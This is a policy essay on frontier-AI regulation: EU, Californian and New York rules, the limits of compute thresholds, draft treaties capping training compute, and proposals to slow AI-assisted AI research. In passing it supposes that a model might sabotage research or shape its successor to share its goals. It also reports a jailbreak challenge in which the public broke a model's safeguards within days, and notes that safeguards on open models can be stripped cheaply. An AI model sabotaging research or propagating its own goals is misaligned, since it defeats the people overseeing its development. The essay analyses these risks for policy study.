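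The AI Office acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its capacity is more doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before enforcement began. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the 10²⁵ compute threshold. It requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the normal budget process.

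### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law relies mostly on disclosure. The governor signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where comparable information goes to regulators. Heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's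 *California SB 53* adds that they must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover models that the developer uses only internally, which is an advantage over rules that begin at the point of sale.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

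According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, and three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The biggest companies already published their own safety frameworks, which helps explain why a large developer could accept the bill.

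New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the original covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. The final version keeps the operations threshold, drops the cost threshold, and adopts California's $500 million revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a duty on large developers, similar to California's, to write and publish safety protocols. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

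The amendments cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The attorney general seeks the penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services also gets broad power to write and enforce rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal law overrides it.

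The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue, for a first violation in New York or any violation in California. Bad publicity may be the stronger incentive to comply, especially if a company has to admit that it broke its own published framework.

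### What a compute threshold misses

These laws depend on compute selecting the right models. The case for using it is mostly practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that compute is objective, essential for training, and possible to estimate in advance. Regulators can also verify it afterwards. Because large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Capability, by contrast, cannot be tested until a model exists.

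The main weakness of compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate has held since negotiators agreed on the EU threshold in December 2023, developers now need about a sixteenth as much compute for the same performance. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need about 6 × 10²³ now, and the Act would no longer presume that it posed systemic risk.

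At the same time, the Act's threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165. It forecasts 81 models above 10²⁶ by then, so the American laws will have the same problem a little later. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, but the compute threshold that triggers the presumption stays fixed until someone changes it.

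*Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary", which it can do without a new law. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. A higher threshold would exempt the unexceptional models but also miss more of the small, efficient ones, and a lower threshold would do the reverse, so no single number fixes both errors.

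Distillation makes small models even harder to catch with a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student gains much of the parent's ability. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. A student with 20 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens therefore counts as using 6 × 10²³ FLOP, plus the compute used to generate any private training data, even if its parent took 10²⁶. Counting the parent's compute would formally make every small descendant of a frontier model a systemic risk, but excluding it gives developers an obvious way to stay below the threshold.

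Reinforcement learning is a smaller gap in the EU threshold than critics first feared. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it to favour the attempts that score well. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the threshold might miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators stretched the Act's wording about cumulative compute "quite far". Five months later the Commission did roughly that, by counting all compute that directly updates the parameters and the private data that a model generates for its own training. Applying the simple formula to the original training text still leaves out the model's attempts at tasks. Even when they are counted, two models with the same total compute can differ widely in ability, because a little extra reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal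 (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025).

None of the three laws counts inference, the compute used to run a finished model. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The main reason for doubt, which the paper also gives, is that many techniques stop helping after a while. A model as capable as GPT-4 might benefit little from 100,000 times its normal inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and the amount of training that inference can replace surely varies by task. No developer can report inference compute before release,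 because much of it depends on how customers later use the model.

People who modify a model can also stay outside the rules. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if, as a guide, it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model for a few hundred dollars would therefore fall far below the threshold, though the modified model may be more dangerous than the original, which the law covers.

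Some dangerous models are small from the start. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it, it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed such models by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU has no separate threshold for biological models, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, as a systemic-risk model. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, which is difficult under its own guidelines because they test for the ability to produce language, images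 or video.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends that lawmakers include a way to update it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker is much harsher, calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari, like the defenders, finds thresholds useful for identifying potentially capable models during training, but he wants other rules to govern models once they are running.

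The defence is sound if a second stage can correct the filter's mistakes. A false alarm means some paperwork for a developer, while a miss means the developer of a dangerous model has no extra duties, so it makes sense to set the threshold fairly low and let developers of harmless models contest their classification. EU law allows corrections in both directions, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In practice, the system depends on the AI Office noticing small but dangerous models, and its 36 evaluators may not have much time to look for them.

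The defence is weaker for California and New York. Officials in those states cannot designate a dangerous model below 10²⁶, so whether the law applies depends on compute. California's technology department will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The revenue test also exempts any developer with little revenue from the heavier duties, including a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before it has a product.

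Lawmakers could partly fix this by adding a second compute threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a rule covering every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of initial training, and any model above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP that has been further trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover many efficient reasoning models. But most serious developers now train their models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would soon apply to nearly everyone, and regulators would still need to test the models to find the dangerous ones.

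## Treaties that would ban training above a compute ceiling

A compute cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, however careful the developer is. Two draft treaties, one from ControlAI's founder and one from MIRI, set out the idea in detail, and both put the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold but would be illegal under either treaty.

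### The 2023 draft and the exempt laboratory

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets two compute thresholds. Above the "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems, including by their own armed forces. Between the "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the moratorium threshold, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute, though the draft gives no test for recognising them.

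Because the ban covers possession and use, it would outlaw many models that people already rely on. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading much frontier training would not count. MIRI's later text fixes this.

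The parties would review the thresholds every year, expecting to lower them as algorithms improved, and would rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run. They would also negotiate to create an international agency that would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and do its own research on very capable AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely, so the same body would enforce the ban and judge whether its own work justified ending it.

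In October 2023 Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis had proposed a stronger version of such a body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The proposal is attractive because a single laboratory would have no competitor to race. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that it could strike a better balance between development and safety research and give more countries a say. But he doubts that governments would create an organisation that might become powerful relative to any of them. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and an international body wouldn't either. They would accept a globally monitored project only as part of the conditions for ending a halt. Their objection seems right to me as far as it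 goes, because a laboratory with a monopoly would not be under pressure to hurry but would still have to know when to stop.

### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use and concentrates on new training. Its main rules depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the run in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
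- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10²³.

The last rule is meant to stop people from greatly improving open-weight models they have already downloaded. Runs in the monitored band may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

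Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models from 2025, and both are well over the ceiling. Under the treaty, people could keep running them but could not train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. They call all their numbers best guesses.

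A rule about training runs is useless if people can train in secret, so the agreement also limits hardware. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, or networked to work together, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a well-run job might use half of that:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

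At that rate the chips reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10²⁴ in 125 million seconds, or about four years. Scher and colleagues give half those times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast. Either way, someone with an undeclared cluster could easily enter the monitored band but would need at least two years to reach the ban. The limit on modifying existing models, 10²³ FLOP, is much weaker, because the same 16 chips would reach it in about five months, or ten weeks in 8-bit arithmetic.

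The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "prohibited". Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

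An executive council would govern all this by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat on the council.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, which Scher and colleagues call a last resort. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The draft also authorises strikes on countries that never joined and so never made that agreement. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could itself start a catastrophe.

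### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and bring them into declared sites. Officials would look for them using sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

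How easily outsiders could find a site depends heavily on its size. The times below assume the same chip speed and 50 per cent use as before, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | Quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months | Probably easy |
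| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month, and it is unclear whether anyone would notice. The same cluster would need six years to complete a run large enough for the American laws to cover. The agreement could therefore probably prevent secret training on that larger scale, but it could not guarantee catching every run above the ceiling.

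New chips are easier to track because few companies can design or make them, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory they need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a diplomatic difficulty because China would sit on the council. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's growing chip industry would need the same monitoring.

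Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from inference. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would allow a finished model to answer users but make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check it against the operator's account. A new way of training over slow connections would defeat the cable restriction, which is one reason the agreement bans research on it.

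Ideally, the chips would report their activity, and the council could switch them off remotely. That technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, any chips left on would need inspectors on site.

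Monitoring inference is harder, and is probably the agreement's most serious technical weakness today. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model isn't helping to design one. When MIRI's team wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, but warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI development, rules would have to cover its use as well as its training. Models have since taken on a growing share of that work. A treaty signed now would probably need inspectors to examine what permitted models were doing, which is far more intrusive than checking cables. Scher and colleagues admit that such monitoring might become impossible.

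### When to lift the limits

MIRI's proposed halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Suggested signs of this include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI leaves the details open, although a government would surely want to know them before signing.

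In July 2026, Finke looked at how earlier treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that defines success and ends when the parties achieve it. Most set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. He then judged possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by their accuracy, their respect for national sovereignty, how easily countries could verify them, and precedent, in that order of importance.

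None of the conditions meets every criterion. Everyone can verify that a fixed date has arrived, but its arrival is not evidence of safety, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A low number of AI incidents is also measurable, but it is weak evidence about more capable models that nobody has built. Safety tests measure safety more directly, but their results are easy to misread. In one test that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and nobody got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

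He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to give members time to stay ahead if an outsider started building one.

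The default matters more than the exact numbers. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the term to run out. Under MIRI's, either the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place by vetoing any increase. Finke's plan is easier to sign, since countries prefer agreements they can leave. But Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might not be long enough, though it might reduce the risk substantially.

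### Objections and the authors' replies

Governments might cheat. MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site once the council orders an inspection, but the council acts by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Military and intelligence data centres would also get less intrusive checks, although they are obvious places to hide a project. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely on each country's spies continuing to watch the other and on asylum for whistleblowers. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so a large secret project would have to keep well-known people out of sight. These safeguards are reasonable for large projects but poorly suited to detecting a handful of people with an unusual idea.

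Better algorithms would also undermine a fixed ceiling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 today after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Lowering the treaty's thresholds would help to offset these gains, but only until the thresholds reached hardware that nobody can monitor.

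That is why the agreement restricts research, which its authors concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They point to American precedents, including a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. It is still unsettled whether that law is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the best-known case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear weapons research also needs rare materials, whereas some AI research needs only a few people and ordinary computers. I think the research ban is the weakest part of the plan, but the plan needs it. If the ban fails, the compute cap delays dangerous models by some years and then stops working.

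Other critics fear the power such a treaty would create. Two governments would decide who could train large models, and officials would monitor data centres and track researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues think the present course is riskier, because if a company succeeds in building superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. That comparison assumes that someone could control superintelligence, which MIRI thinks nobody can do at present. It also gives smaller countries no reason to trust a council on which they have no seat.

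A cap would also prevent some of the benefits of more capable models, though exempting narrow medical systems would preserve some of them. No one knows how large the losses from a long halt would be, because they depend on which inventions it would prevent.

The most immediate obstacle is the lack of political will. Scher and colleagues propose building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They also warn that more chips, better algorithms and secret state facilities would make a later treaty harder to verify.

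### Halting new data centres

Some campaigners would instead stop the construction of AI data centres. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in the United States, and more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for one. The groups were mainly concerned about electricity bills, water and pollution. Sanders also wanted to give democracy time to catch up with the technology.

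A construction moratorium is far easier to enforce than a compute cap. Data centres need permits and power connections, they are easy to see, and a single country or county can act without a treaty. A moratorium also appeals to people who have no opinion about superintelligence. But it limits the growth of total computing power without limiting the size of any particular training run. A site with 100,000 H100s can already complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 23 days, and its owner could install faster chips without constructing a new building. The moratorium would also hold back hospitals and businesses that only want to use existing models, and developers could build abroad unless other countries adopted one too.

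MIRI's draft includes a more targeted version, in which the council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year to enough for replacing old ones and expanding modestly. MIRI also considered destroying existing chips and the supply chain, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI, provided that monitoring works. Limits on hardware look more attractive to someone who doubts that inspectors can tell permitted from forbidden uses.

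### What governments have done so far

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence". That is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the two governments discussed a ban on superintelligence. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

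On 11 November, a direct line between the US and China for serious AI incidents was still only planned. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to create the line and share testing methods. After Trump and Xi Jinping met there, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the incident line has opened. The line would not limit anyone's training, but it could be a first step of the kind MIRI suggests, and Miotti's draft treaty also included a hotline.

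On 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). At the same meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways of verifying what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. These requests would not require a compute ceiling.

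ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting them would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that depends on controlling who can train and modify models. Either country can veto a Security Council resolution, so Altman's appeal cannot lead to a binding one unless the United States changes its position.

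Britain will lead the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. For now this is only a stated intention. The G20 cannot pass binding law, and it works by consensus, so Britain would need to win over the United States, a member that had just told the Council not to take this approach.

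## Limits on using AI to speed up AI research

A ceiling on training runs leaves a company free to use the models it has already trained, including to design better ones. That mattered little while people did nearly all the research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, as AI agents took over more of the work. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

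Compute thresholds do not account for better training methods, and AI may now find those methods faster. The main American proposals of 2026 would therefore limit how much of its compute a company may use for AI research, and how soon its newest models may help with that research.

### What the lab employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Over 1,300 people signed it, according to IFP. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Google. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone,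 and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, unlike those of the 2023 pause letter. They also did not specify a capability level at which a slowdown should begin or a rule that would bring it about. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it when the time came. The vague wording probably helped people from competing companies to sign, but it left the policy to others.

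Some wanted the companies to begin without waiting for the federal government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said so in a comment when he signed. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than government.

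The most detailed response to the July letter was the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later. The group proposed a pause, fixed shares of compute, an age limit on the models used for research, and eventually a ceiling on each company's assessed risk, implemented through safety cases. It had spent "the better part of a week" on these ideas and called them tentative.

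### A pause that keeps the chips running

In the simplest version, the government would order frontier companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Any chips that customers did not need would sit idle. The companies would keep their revenue and people could still use chatbots, but nobody could train a frontier model, even for internal use. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until officials can set up rules that let training resume.

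Auditing would be fairly easy, because any training run would be a violation. An auditor would need to see what each cluster was running and confirm that the customers were real. But a company could prepare for the end of the pause by generating and storing training data, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Progress might jump when the pause ended.

The rule would also stop most safety research that needs compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt some of it, but an exemption would require distinguishing safety research from research that makes models more capable, a problem that a total ban avoids.

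### Fixed shares of compute

The next proposal allows some training. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers, and either use at least 25 per cent for published safety research or donate that share to safety non-profits. This would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do research.

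Requiring publication makes the scheme easier to enforce. A regulator would find it very hard to judge whether a project is safety research, since companies know far more about their own work and many projects are only partly about safety. Under this rule, the auditor mostly has to check that the company published the code and the results. Publication also discourages companies from using their safety compute to improve their models, because they would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

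Requiring researchers to publish their experiments might lead them to avoid using the company's production code, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if a company used all of it for capabilities, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

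Auditors with roughly an employee's access would check that the 70 per cent set aside for customers really served them. A company could get round the rule by having a friendly outside firm use the model to generate training data and then buying that data, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The proposal therefore forbids both buying AI-generated data and training on customer data. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice without auditors if penalties were harsh enough.

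Five per cent is also less restrictive than it sounds. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 50,000 of them for capabilities, and at half their peak speed these could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 46 days. The rule would constrain the company, which would have no capability compute left for experiments during that time, but it would not prevent a very large run. The share also grows with the company. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, uses a projection in which compute grows by about 180 per cent a year. At that rate, 5 per cent of next year's chips equals 14 per cent of this year's. Safety research can also advance capabilities, and the AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that this effect is equivalent to another 5 per cent of compute, which doubles the effective share for capabilities.

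The group's more basic reservation about constant shares is that most of the extra time they gain comes while models are still relatively weak. A slowdown would be more useful later, when the risks are higher and the models can help with safety research. But constant shares apply the same percentages to every company, so a hostile official cannot easily use them to punish one, as the official could with a risk assessment that depends on judgement.

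### Making researchers use older models

Another of the group's rules restricts research tools rather than compute. Companies could use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could sell a new model to the public immediately, so outsiders would often use it before the company's own researchers did. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

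The effect of the rule depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that better models double the speed of research every *d* months. A company limited to models that are *w* months old then works at 2^(−*w*/*d*) of the speed it could otherwise reach. If the doubling time is two years, a nine-month rule leaves research at 77 per cent of full speed. If it is six months, the figure is 35 per cent. The formula leaves out shortages of compute and data, but it shows why the rule is attractive as a compromise, since people who doubt that AI will speed up research much should expect the rule to slow it only a little.

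Auditors would have to look at what staff asked the newer models to do and decide whether it counted as AI research. That is much harder than counting chips. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up a database may be improving a customer product, a training system or both. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop them if companies abused them.

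A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that it is also unclear when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so a company could declare training finished early, start the nine-month period, and keep improving the model. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up for months without real-world evidence about the models' alignment. This concern seems less serious because the rule allows public release, though researchers would have to wait longer to learn how a model behaves when it does research.

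### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei has proposed a version of this rule, as part of a US law, that would last for a much shorter time. The law would initially bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere on a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

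The auditor would need to know when training finished and what the company used the model for during the wait. A company could game the phrase "significantly greater" by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that none of them was significant. The proposal allows safety research, so a company could also describe its capability work that way.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait "as an experiment", shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and to research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen it. The effect of the wait also depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. If the company already spent a week testing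 a model before letting researchers use it, the commitment adds only one more week.

The company has also postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An auditor could easily confirm that a large run had not started, but Anthropic can keep to the delay and still lose little time because its other research continues.

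The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day promise "lame". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that, after self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, which Häggström considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks.

### How much time the waits would gain

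Research continues with the previous model during each wait, so the total delay isn't simply the sum of the waits. The AI Futures Project has tried to account for this with a computer model of AI progress. The project reports delays to two milestones: AI that can do AI research as well as the best humans, which fully automates that research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
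|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The same model gives the two or three days mentioned earlier for the six-week pretraining delay. Lifland considers the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but wants a longer one. The waits delay the later milestone more because AI would be improving faster by then, so a two-month-old model would be further behind the newest one.

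Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that this is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Their result depends on the same assumptions as the AI Futures Project's figures, so it does not confirm them.

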